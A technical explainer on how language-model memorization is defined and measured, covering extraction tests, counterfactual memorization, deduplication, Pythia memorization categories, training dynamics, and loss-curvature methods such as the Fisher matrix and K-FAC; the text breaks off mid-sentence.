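# Memorization, factual recall and reasoning in language models, and whether they can be separated

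## What memorization means and how it is measured

Large language models learn from very large collections of text. They can repeat some of that text word for word, recall facts from it in new wordings, and solve problems that appear nowhere in it. Memorization usually means the word-for-word repetition, though researchers often use the term for stored facts as well. Some study it because of concerns about copyright or leaked private data, and others to learn how much of a model's skill depends on stored text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, propose that these abilities lie on a spectrum from recitation to reasoning. The same piece of text can count as memorized under one common definition and not under another, so judging their proposal requires care about which definition is meant.

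### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole continuation $s$ after a prompt $p$ is the product of these one-token probabilities:

$$P(s \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(t_i \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

To produce text, a program picks one token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token.

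The weights are the numbers inside the model that turn a prompt into probabilities. Training runs the model on real text and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and a perplexity of 1 means it gave every correct token a probability of 1. Merullo and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 19 for OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on a general sample of text. Perplexity falls towards 1 on a passage the model has almost memorized.

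Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, where every position in the text can draw information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately by multiplying its numbers by large matrices of weights. Research on stored facts has concentrated on the MLP layers, but no part of a transformer is set aside for quotations, facts or methods. Training stores everything in the same matrices for the same purpose, predicting the next token, so experiments are needed to find out whether the different kinds of content end up separate.

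### Completing a passage word for word

The most common test of memorization requires only the model and its training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the model produces it under greedy decoding when given a $k$-token prompt that precedes it in the training data. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

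A common version sets $k$ to 32 and checks the next 32 tokens. This choice has more to do with limiting computation than with theory. Running a model once over all its training data takes about a third of the computation that training took, so *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence. It scored each passage by the share of tokens that match, so an extractable passage scores 1. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorted the extractable passages into recitation of heavily duplicated text, reconstruction of text that follows a simple pattern, and recollection of the rest.

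How much a model appears to have memorized depends heavily on test settings such as prompt length. Carlini and colleagues built a test set with far more duplicated passages than a random sample would contain. The same model, with six billion weights, completed 33% of the passages from prompts of 50 tokens and 65% from prompts of 450.

Greedy decoding also hides how likely a model is to reproduce a passage, because it gives only a yes or no from one attempt. If a model gives each of 32 correct tokens a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the passage in about 72% of random samples; at 0.9 per token, the rate is about 3%. Both passages count as extractable under greedy decoding. A passage fails the test if a single wrong token is slightly more likely than the right one, even though sampling might produce the passage quite often. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic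 extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports the probability of extracting a passage over many attempts.

A more basic problem is that a model can pass the test without having stored anything. Carlini and colleagues ran their prompts through GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a similar-sized model trained on the data the passages came from. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens, or common phrases.

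Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected the 50-token sequences that a model could complete from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. They searched the data for a sample of the sequences it completed and found near-duplicates of every one, which the filter had missed. A much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a deleted sequence, reduced this share to about 1%, mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment on an OLMo-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, which completed 74.4% of the sequences although it had never seen them verbatim.

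### Leaving the text out of training

Retraining suggests a different definition. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure how much better a model predicts a document $x$ when the training data include it:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M(x) \mid x \text{ in the training data}] - \mathbb{E}[M(x) \mid x \text{ left out}]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly, and the averages run over many models. For each of three collections of text, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. A press release in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-market notice, one of many a website had generated from the same template, scored 0.04, because the models that weren't trained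 on it were trained on many similar notices.

The more copies of a passage the training data contain, the more likely it is to be extractable. Counterfactual memorization, however, tends to fall as the number of copies rises, because deleting one copy of a common text changes the model little. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between counterfactual memorization and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39.

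*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) connects two of these definitions by showing that the extraction test estimates counterfactual memorization if we assume the model could not have completed the string without training on it. That assumption is reasonable for a long, intricate passage but poor for a short or simple one. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different baseline. While a model trains on other text, its loss on an excluded string first falls as the model learns the language, then rises as it begins to overfit the text it has seen. The paper treats the lowest loss as the best that general learning can do, and counts a string as memorized only when training on it brings the loss below that point.

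This retraining takes far too much compute for a large model. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a substitute that needs no retraining. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because "John Doe" is likely after many prompts. The metric therefore divides the probability of a continuation after its own prompt by its average probability after random prompts from the training data, and a sequence counts as memorized only if this ratio is high. In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the extraction test labels memorized failed this requirement. The evidence that the ratio tracks the counterfactual measure is more limited. The two had a correlation of 0.71 over 50 passages, all ending in names, in a model with 124 million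 weights.

### Knowing a fact in any wording

Neither measure suits facts, because people expect a model to state them in sentences it has never read. Under an early convention, which *Defining Knowledge* (2024) traces to 2019, a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But the same model may fill the gap differently when the sentence is paraphrased. *Inside-Out* (2025) sets a stricter standard. It represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (France, capital, Paris), and considers every paraphrase of the question, every way of writing the right answer, and plausible wrong answers such as New York. By this standard, a model knows the fact perfectly if it ranks right answers above wrong ones for every phrasing of the question.

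A model can store a sentence without knowing the fact it states. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), an early model that had memorized statements such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" could use them to complete rewordings such as "Barack Obama is from" in only about 20% of cases. Larger models also show this gap. When *The Cost of Compression* (2026) taught a 32-billion-weight model increasing numbers of invented facts, the model began to fail on paraphrased questions before it failed on direct ones. The name used in a question may matter as much as the rest of the wording. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect of the name by asking for the same fact under several names for the same entity.

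### Four cases

The four examples below show how much the definitions differ. The verdicts follow from the definitions and results above, applied to a capable model.

| Text | Completes the next 32 tokens exactly? | Does leaving out one document matter? | Right in any wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common software licence | Yes | Hardly | Does not apply |
| "1, 2, 3, 4" and onwards | Yes | No | Does not apply |
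| "Paris is the capital of France" | Too short to test | No | Yes |
| 30 + 60 | Too short to test | No | Yes |

The licence is the plainest case of stored text, but the counterfactual measure barely detects it because so many other copies remain when one is removed. Tiwari and colleagues' ratio would probably give the same result as the extraction test, since the middle of a licence is very unlikely after a random prompt. Reciting the licence doesn't show whether the model can answer a question about what it permits.

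A counting sequence scores the same as the licence, but for a different reason. Prashanth and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce such a sequence perfectly even if it never occurred in training.

A low counterfactual score could be misleading, because a fact can score low even though the model learned it from its training data. Zhang and colleagues give "Paris is a city in France" as an example of the general knowledge that their measure is meant to ignore. The model would presumably lose this fact if every mention of it were removed, but the score is low because the experiment removes only one document at a time.

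The sum 30 + 60 is the hardest example to classify. A model that gets it right in digits, in words and in reverse order might be computing the answer or recalling it from a memorized table. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough to store. None of the three definitions distinguishes recall from computation. Doing so requires testing the model on sums it is unlikely to have seen, or examining its internal computations.

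### The spectrum claim and its parts

Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, examine the weights directly. They rank directions in weight space by loss curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in that direction. Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, describes a spectrum with recitation at one end, logical reasoning at the other, and arithmetic and factual recall in between. On their account, Paris belongs in the middle because it is a specific item that the model must have stored, but it is not tied to any one sentence.

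This is really three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The ordering claim is that tasks differ in how much they depend on specifics the model has stored. Researchers can test this from the model's behaviour alone, by changing the names and numbers in a problem, supplying the source text with the question, or comparing its performance on common and rare facts.

The location claim holds that this order reflects different weights. It could be false even if the ordering claim is true, since one set of weights might serve every task while some tasks also need more stored detail. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, show how hard it is to infer the location claim from the ordering claim. They describe 24 sets of test questions as lying on a continuum from retrieval (recalling information with little change) to reasoning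 (deriving an answer through intermediate steps). They then trained a simple classifier to identify the right answer from a model's internal state before the model replied. For one model, the classifier beat a naive guess by 69 percentage points on a knowledge-heavy set of science questions and by 18 on a set of logic questions, but by only 22 on a second knowledge-heavy set. Another of their internal measurements depended largely on how the prompt ended. They did not alter any part of the model, and they describe their results as associations and draw no causal conclusions.

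The removal claim, that someone can take out the weights behind one ability and leave the others working, is the hardest to support. An experiment must change the weights, show that the target ability is gone and the others are intact, and show that a little further training does not bring the target back. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed memories from a model, and they expect that some of the suppressed text could resurface.

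Three variables affect all of these claims: how often a text occurs in the training data, the type of fact a question concerns, and the type of task the model faces. A model that can help a biologist may also contain details that would help someone make a pathogen. Its developer would like to delete those details but keep the model's ability to reason about biology. If the details and the ability share weights, deletion will either leave some of the dangerous details in place or damage the ability.

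## Repeated, predictable and rare text

How often a text occurs in the training data is the best-studied influence on whether a model memorizes it. Repetition does not explain every case, so Prashanth and colleagues separate recitation from reconstruction and recollection. They developed these categories from earlier work on duplicates.

### Copies and deduplication

Text is often copied from one web page to another, so any large collection of web text contains duplicates. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four standard collections and found duplicates in all of them. C4, a collection of 360 million web documents, contained one garbled 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times, even though its makers had already tried to remove duplicates.

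One of the two methods Lee and colleagues used finds every stretch of at least 50 tokens that occurs word for word in more than one document. Comparing all pairs of passages would take too long, so the program joins the whole collection into one string, takes the text from each position to the end, and sorts these pieces alphabetically. Pieces that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, so a single pass through the sorted list finds the repeats. Such stretches contained 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in a collection of news articles.

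The other method looks for documents that are nearly the same, such as flight advertisements that differ only in their cities and dates. It treats each document as the set of all its five-token sequences and measures the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A hashing technique called MinHash avoids comparing every pair. It flags two documents with index $s$ as a possible match with probability $1-(1-s^{20})^{450}$, which is 99.5% when $s$ is 0.8 and 0.04% when $s$ is 0.5. A flagged pair counts as duplicates if changing less than a fifth of the tokens would turn one document into the other.

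Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on each cleaned version, and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the tokens a model produced belonged to a 50-token passage copied from its training data. The share fell to 0.19% when near-duplicates were removed and to 0.14% when exact duplicates were removed. Perplexity stayed about the same or improved on most test text, but rose on passages that had copies in the original training data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), however, found that much smaller models had a higher loss on ordinary C4 text after deduplication, perhaps because the test text also contained duplicates.

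Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that the rate at which models reproduce a passage rises more than proportionally with its number of copies in the training data. Carlini and colleagues instead measured the share of passages that are extractable, and found that it rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of copies is multiplied by a given factor. The share rises in the same way with model size and prompt length. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points on their test set. Given prompts of 150 tokens, a model with 2.7 billion weights completed 53.6% of the passages that had 100 copies.

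Carlini and colleagues also tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing exact duplicates cut the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. For passages with more than about 100 copies, deduplication made no difference, and they suspected that it had missed some variants.

Passages with more copies were sometimes harder to complete. For T5, a family of models trained to fill gaps in text, passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to complete than passages with 159 to 196. Most passages in the less common group were mostly blank space. A model with six billion weights failed on some passages that occurred thousands of times, often because it got a few unimportant characters wrong. Copy counts therefore have to be interpreted together with how predictable the text is.

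### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia's developers trained the models on a deduplicated version of a collection called the Pile, and published both this data and a list of the passages that each model completes in the 32-token test.

A passage is a candidate for recitation if its last 32 tokens, the part the model has to complete, occur at least six times in the training data. A program checks the remaining passages for patterns. It splits each passage into pieces, tries different cycle lengths, and checks whether the pieces at the same point in each cycle are identical or are numbers that rise in equal steps. A passage that fits is a candidate for reconstruction, and any other passage is a candidate for recollection. These rules depend only on the text, so researchers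 can also apply them to passages the model did not memorize and compare those with the memorized ones.

Recited text includes Bible verses, software licences, web-page code and a list of standard Java commands that occurs 18,963 times. Reconstructed text includes a list of the numbers from 181 upwards, which occurs in that form only twice. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* gives a similar example from genetics: "SEQ ID NO: 478 is the determined cDNA sequence for clone 27712". Both numbers rise by one with each new sentence. A model completed the text perfectly, but the paper estimates that it could have done equally well through general learning. Recollected text includes a passage from the Gospel of Luke that occurs four times and a short encyclopedia entry on an Israeli settlement that occurs twice.

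Prashanth and colleagues based the threshold of six on perplexity, which is usually lower on passages a model has memorized and so helps predict which ones it will complete. They measured the gap in perplexity between memorized and unmemorized passages at each number of copies. In the 12-billion-weight model, the gap was widest at six copies. It almost vanished for heavily copied text, presumably because the model predicts such text well even when it gets some tokens wrong. They also tried thresholds of more than one copy and more than ten, and neither generally did better. Six is therefore a reasonable threshold, though the results don't depend on that exact number.

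The counts for models of different sizes show which category grows fastest:

| Weights | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection | Recollection as a share of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 362,550 | 30,430 | 18,468 | 4.5% |
| 1 billion | 878,456 | 49,253 | 105,163 | 10.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 1,416,014 | 53,968 | 210,314 | 12.5% |
| 12 billion | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 | 13.3% |

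Prashanth and colleagues report that recollection grows from 4.49% of memorized passages in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest, but their own counts give 13.3% for the largest. They also suggest that the largest model made a late breakthrough in learning complex templates, based on a rise in reconstruction from 3.0% to 4.1% near the end of training. Their counts put the final share at 2.9%.

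The main trend holds after the correction. Between the smallest and largest models, recollection grew about 13.5-fold, recitation 4.3-fold and reconstruction 1.8-fold. Even a small model can continue a number series, but memorizing rare text seems to require a larger one. Recitation still makes up more than four-fifths of the total, although the training data had been deduplicated. The deduplication compared whole documents, so it did not remove passages repeated across otherwise different documents.

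Prashanth and colleagues tested whether the categories were meaningful by building three statistical predictors of memorization from features such as copy count, perplexity and the frequency of individual tokens. The first used one formula for all passages, and the second used a separate formula for each of the three categories. The third also used three formulas, but divided the passages at the cut-offs an automatic search found best. The predictor based on their categories was the most accurate overall, but it did poorly on recollection, where many of the passages it identified as memorized had not been.

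The formulas also differed. Rare tokens made recollection less likely, but an unusual prompt made it more likely, probably because such a prompt occurs only before that one continuation and so identifies it. Extra copies made rare passages more likely to be memorized but had little effect once a passage had more than five copies.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the steady rise that Carlini and colleagues found up to 900 copies. The predictor is probably the weaker evidence. It assumes a straight-line effect of a count that runs from six to many thousands, but the effect depends on ratios. It also includes perplexity, which repetition lowers, so perplexity may account for some of the effect of extra copies.

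### Copies that are not quite identical

A count of exact copies misses passages that differ by a few words. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether these near-duplicates help a model memorize. They generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens, planted ten copies of each in a set of books, and trained an existing 1.3-billion-weight model on those books. In some runs the copies were identical, and in others all but one had some tokens replaced.

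Shilov and colleagues then measured how well the model's loss distinguished the planted sequences from similar ones it had never seen. Their score is the probability that a planted sequence looks more familiar than an unseen one, so guessing would give 0.5. The score was 0.59 with one copy and 0.90 with ten identical copies. It was still 0.87 with four tokens replaced in each altered copy, and 0.68 with 32 replaced.

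Almost 30% of the duplicated sequences that Shilov and colleagues collected from the Pile had at least one near-duplicate that differed by no more than four tokens. For 10%, there were as many near-duplicates as exact copies. A passage with four exact copies may therefore have appeared in training, in exact or slightly altered form, much more often than its place in the recollection category suggests. Prashanth and colleagues noticed that recollected text is often legal or biblical, and suggested that models memorize the slight differences in translation or numbering between versions.

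However, they also counted passages similar to each recollection candidate and found that having more of them did not make memorization more likely and, if anything, made it less likely. The two findings may be compatible, since Shilov and colleagues measured familiarity, while the extraction test requires the model to reproduce every token. A near-duplicate could make a passage more familiar but also make the model more likely to produce the wrong word where the versions differ.

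*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) concludes that whether a passage is memorized depends on how much of it recurs elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, measured in eight-token fragments. The paper compares memorized passages with unmemorized ones that started at nearly the same loss and improved by nearly the same amount after one training step.

For larger models, even a paraphrase may act as a copy. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight changes that training on different documents would produce. In more capable models, documents with the same meaning produced increasingly similar changes, while in smaller models the similarity depended on shared wording. Some of the growth in recollection with model size could therefore come from better use of related text rather than better memory for text seen once or twice.

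*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) accounts for near-duplicates by counting a passage as part of the training data if anything within a set distance of it occurs there. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) controls repetition directly. It adds book excerpts to web text between 1 and 128 times each, after discarding duplicates and excerpts that a model trained on the web text had already learned. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) uses random strings of zeros and ones, which have no pattern to exploit, and counts how many presentations a model needs to learn each one.

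### How training writes and overwrites a passage

Counting the copies of a text gives little information about how repetition changes a model's weights. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) study this effect by dividing up the changes in the model's loss during training.

Suppose we want to follow one passage, $x$. A training step runs the model on a batch of texts and moves the weights, after which the loss on $x$ is slightly higher or lower than before. Several things contribute to that step. Each text in the batch pushes the weights in its own direction. Momentum carries over some of the movement from earlier steps, and weight decay shrinks all the weights a little. Eichin and colleagues show that the change in loss is exactly the sum of these contributions, where the contribution of any one source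 $\rho$ is:

$$I_\rho(x) = -\,\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert \times \lVert u_\rho \rVert \times \cos(\Phi(x), u_\rho)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, which lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. They average this gradient along the path from the old weights to the new ones, which makes the sum exact. The vector $u_\rho$ lists how much the source $\rho$ subtracts from each weight.

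The length of $\Phi(x)$ is the passage's sensitivity, or how strongly its loss responds to changes in the weights. The length of $u_\rho$ is the update size, or how far this source moves the weights. The cosine is the alignment between the two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. The update lowers the loss on $x$ if the alignment is positive, raises it if the alignment is negative, and doesn't change it if the alignment is zero, even when the update is large.

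Eichin and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, focusing on the one with a billion. For each model they took 32 recited passages and 32 recollected ones. They added two control groups of 32 passages that the finished model cannot complete. Passages in one group had more than five copies each, and those in the other had five or fewer. They left out code and repetitive text.

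Pythia's developers saved the model at many points in training, but did not release the momentum and scaling values needed to reproduce each training step. Eichin and colleagues therefore simulated one further step from each saved version, using other training text with the test passages mixed in. They estimated the scaling values and omitted momentum, so the simulated steps may have had different effects from the real ones.

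They also found that 10–20% of the passages they drew from the published list of memorized text failed to reproduce. Usually only a few tokens were wrong, and they attribute the errors to small numerical differences between computers. This matters little for their own analysis, but the category counts come from the same list, so the categories' shares will be off if failures are more common in some categories than in others.

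In the billion-weight model, alignment between a passage and its own update averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited text, about 0.25 for recollected text and about 0.18 for the controls. Further training on a passage therefore tends to reinforce it more if it is memorized than if it is ordinary.

The rest of the training data affected recited and recollected text differently. Its alignment with recited passages was negative from step 256 of about 143,000 and kept falling until the end of training. Its alignment with recollected passages and controls stayed near zero. Weight decay also worked against recited text. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other data keeps overwriting recited passages, so the model needs further copies to restore them. Recollected passages mostly depend on directions in weight space that other training does not disturb.

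Some of this difference may come from how the groups were chosen. A rare passage has few chances to be relearned, so it will usually be extractable at the end of training only if other data did not damage it. A repeated passage can be damaged many times and still be extractable at the end. The result fits the explanation, but it does not show that rare text is generally safe from overwriting, or why some rare passages are not overwritten.

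The overwriting of recited text was concentrated in the model's lowest layers, where memorized passages were also most sensitive to change. It was weaker in larger models, so fewer copies might be enough for them to retain a passage. This would help explain why larger models memorize more rare text.

### When memorization begins

Much of the learning happens early. By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, the billion-weight model predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages correctly. Completing whole passages took longer, and only about half of them passed the extraction test midway through training. Similarly, at 58% of training, the 12-billion-weight model completed 46% as many passages as it did at the end.

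The model's score on a test of basic grammar also levelled off at around step 10,000, so Eichin and colleagues suggest that memorization and generalization develop in parallel. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found a clearer order between the two. They trained tiny models on an invented language whose grammar allows exactly two million sentences. A model that knew the grammar perfectly but had memorized no sentences would need $\log_2(2{,}000{,}000) \approx 20.9$ bits to encode each one. A model can encode the training sentences in fewer bits only by memorizing them.

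At first, the number of bits needed to encode training sentences and unseen sentences fell together towards a limit of 20.9. In the larger of these models, the number later dropped below that limit for training sentences but rose for unseen ones, as memorization damaged the generalization that had come first.

The difference is probably due largely to the data. No core sentence in the invented language is much more common than any other, so none is learned earlier because of its frequency. Web text contains passages with thousands of copies, which a model can begin to learn within the first few hundred steps. The tiny models also trained on a small set of sentences for up to a million steps, so those sentences were repeated far more often than most of Pythia's training text.

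### Predicting and disabling memorized text

Eichin and colleagues tested their account by predicting which of their 128 passages the finished model would complete. At step 10,000, a simple classifier using only the loss on each passage was right 84.4% of the time. Adding sensitivity, update size and the alignment measures raised this to 90.6%. In the largest model they tested, the same additions raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%.

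They also tried to disable the 64 memorized passages. They ranked the weights, excluding the embeddings that convert tokens into numbers, by how much each had helped the model learn those passages. Setting the top 0.002% to zero stopped the billion-weight model from completing any of them, while the loss on the control passages changed by less than 0.1. This is good evidence that those weights matter for those passages. But the test used the same passages that had determined which weights to remove, so it does not show that the weights matter for memorized text in general. A small change in loss on 64 ordinary passages is also weak evidence about whether the model can still reason.

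In the same model, disabling a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) left only six of the 64 memorized passages extractable and raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25. This affected both recited and recollected passages, so in a small model the two kinds seem to depend on some of the same components. The search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

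### Guess or recall

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for the categories in the attention layers of three larger Pythia models. A model computes attention weights afresh for each text, and they measure how much each position draws on every earlier one. For a 64-token passage they form a 64-by-64 grid, in which a repeated phrase appears as a diagonal line. Dentan and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks to sort these grids into categories. If recitation, reconstruction and recollection use the prompt differently, a network should be able to tell them apart.

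Dentan and colleagues compared 54 ways of dividing up the passages and rated each by the F1 score of its worst-performing category. F1 is high only if the network finds most members of a category and rarely includes anything else. The original taxonomy, with unmemorized text as a fourth category, scored 64.7 out of 100, and recollection was its worst category. The best result, 89.0, came from three categories: unmemorized text, "guess" and "recall". A passage counts as a guess if about half of its continuation can be predicted from the prompt. Recall covers all other memorized text, however many copies it has. Sorting into three categories is easier than sorting into four, but the advantage remained after they corrected for this.

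They conclude that language models may only appear to memorize passages from a few copies. The supposedly rare passages may have near-duplicates or follow patterns that the reconstruction rule misses.

Their results support a narrower conclusion. When they kept the original rule for reconstruction and merged all other memorized text into one category, the score was 87.7, almost as good as with their new definition. The distinction between predictable text and other memorized text is therefore well supported, and only the division by number of copies does not show clearly in attention.

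That is compatible with what Eichin and colleagues found, because two passages could be overwritten to very different degrees during training and still produce similar attention patterns in the finished model. Dentan and colleagues also left out the MLP layers, where Eichin and colleagues found the strongest alignment between memorized passages and their own updates. Similar attention patterns cannot establish how many copies or near-duplicates of a passage were in the training data, so Dentan and colleagues rely on earlier work that searched it.

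The two studies differ more sharply over where memorization happens. Dentan and colleagues associate the lower layers with guessing and the highest layers with recall. Eichin and colleagues found that the lower layers mattered most, even though they excluded code and repetitive text, the most obvious material for guessing. Eichin and colleagues' evidence is stronger for the smaller models because they intervened on the weights, whereas Dentan and colleagues inferred location from what their image-recognition networks responded to. If recited and recollected text do share mechanisms, a weight edit that suppresses recited text, such as the one Merullo and colleagues use, should also suppress some recollected text.

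## Loss curvature as a measure of how widely weights are used

Merullo and colleagues run a model on a sample of ordinary training text, measure how much the average loss depends on each direction in weight space, and remove the parts of the weights that barely affect that loss. They choose these parts without a list of memorized passages, but expect memorized text to depend on them more than other text does.

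### Sharp for one text, flat on average

Suppose we move a trained model's weights a small distance $t$ along some direction. If training has brought the loss to a local minimum, a step either way raises it by about $\frac{1}{2}ht^2$, where $h$ is the loss curvature in that direction. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by about 0.005 if the curvature is 1.

The loss on a passage that a model recites exactly should have high curvature in at least one direction, because a small change to the weights that store the passage is enough to disrupt the recitation. A skill that relies on a general pattern should be less affected by the same change, so the curvature of its loss should be lower.

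Averaging over the dataset reverses this order. The curvature of an average loss is the average of the individual curvatures. If 1,000 training examples all use a direction, each with curvature 1, the average is 1. If only one memorized example uses a direction, with curvature 100, and the other 999 have zero curvature along it, the average is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The second direction therefore has a tenth of the first's average curvature, although its curvature on the memorized example is 100 times higher.

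Average curvature combines how many examples use a direction with how strongly each one depends on it. Over 1,000 examples, a direction that ten examples use with curvature 100 has the same average as a direction that all of them use with curvature 1. A passage that occurs a thousand times in the data also counts a thousand times in the average. Low average curvature is therefore a better sign of rare text than of heavily repeated text.

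Evidence that memorized examples have high loss curvature is mixed. Some of the earlier work that Merullo and colleagues cite measured how the loss responds to changes in the input, not the weights, though they consider the difference unimportant here. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured the same kind of curvature in models that generate images by removing noise. Average curvature over the training images rose as the models began to copy them. But once a model had memorized heavily, the curvature of an individual image did not predict how often the model copied it.

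Curvature can also be high for reasons other than memorization. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) points out that simple parts of an image can have high curvature even when the model has not memorized them. Subtracting the curvature of a less-trained model located the memorized parts more precisely.

For language models, the closest evidence is Eichin and colleagues' measurement of sensitivity, which is related to curvature but not identical to it. In their billion-weight model, recited passages had the highest sensitivity. Recollected passages were about as sensitive as the unmemorized controls early in training, and less sensitive than recited passages later. The starting assumption therefore has more support for repeated text than for rare text, although the averaging argument works best for rare text.

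### The Fisher matrix and K-FAC

A full account of curvature requires the second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix instead, which needs only first derivatives:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)^\top\right]$$

Here $x$ is a stretch of text and $y$ is a next token drawn from the model's own predictions. To see why this measures curvature, differentiate $\log p$ twice:

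$$-\nabla^2 \log p = \nabla \log p\, \nabla \log p^\top - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}$$

Averaging the last term over the model's predictions gives the sum of $\nabla^2 p$ over all possible tokens. That sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. Only $F$ remains, so $F$ is the average curvature of the loss when the answers are drawn from the model's own predictions.

This matrix is still far too large to compute. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 11,000 columns holds 44 million weights, and its Fisher matrix would have about 1.9 quadrillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) gets round this by using the structure of a single layer. Let $a$ be the vector of activations entering a weight matrix $W$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $Wa$. The gradient for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is then simply $g_i a_j$, so each entry of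 the Fisher matrix is an average of the form $\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k a_j a_l]$. K-FAC replaces it with the product of two separate averages, $\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\,\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l]$. In matrix form:

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The replacement would be exact if gradients and activations varied independently. In a real model they are not quite independent, but $G$ and $A$ together have only about 137 million entries in this example.

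The directions of high and low curvature follow from the eigenvectors of $G$ and $A$. Let $u_i$ be an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$. Each pair gives an eigenvector of $G \otimes A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The pair corresponds to a matrix $u_i v_j^\top$ of the same size as $W$, which maps the part of the input along $v_j$ to an output along $u_i$. The eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strong that part of the input usually is, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the loss responds to that part of the output. Their product, the curvature mass of the pair, is high only if ordinary text produces strong inputs along $v_j$ and the loss is sensitive to the output along $u_i$.

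Merullo and colleagues rewrite $W$ as a sum over these channels:

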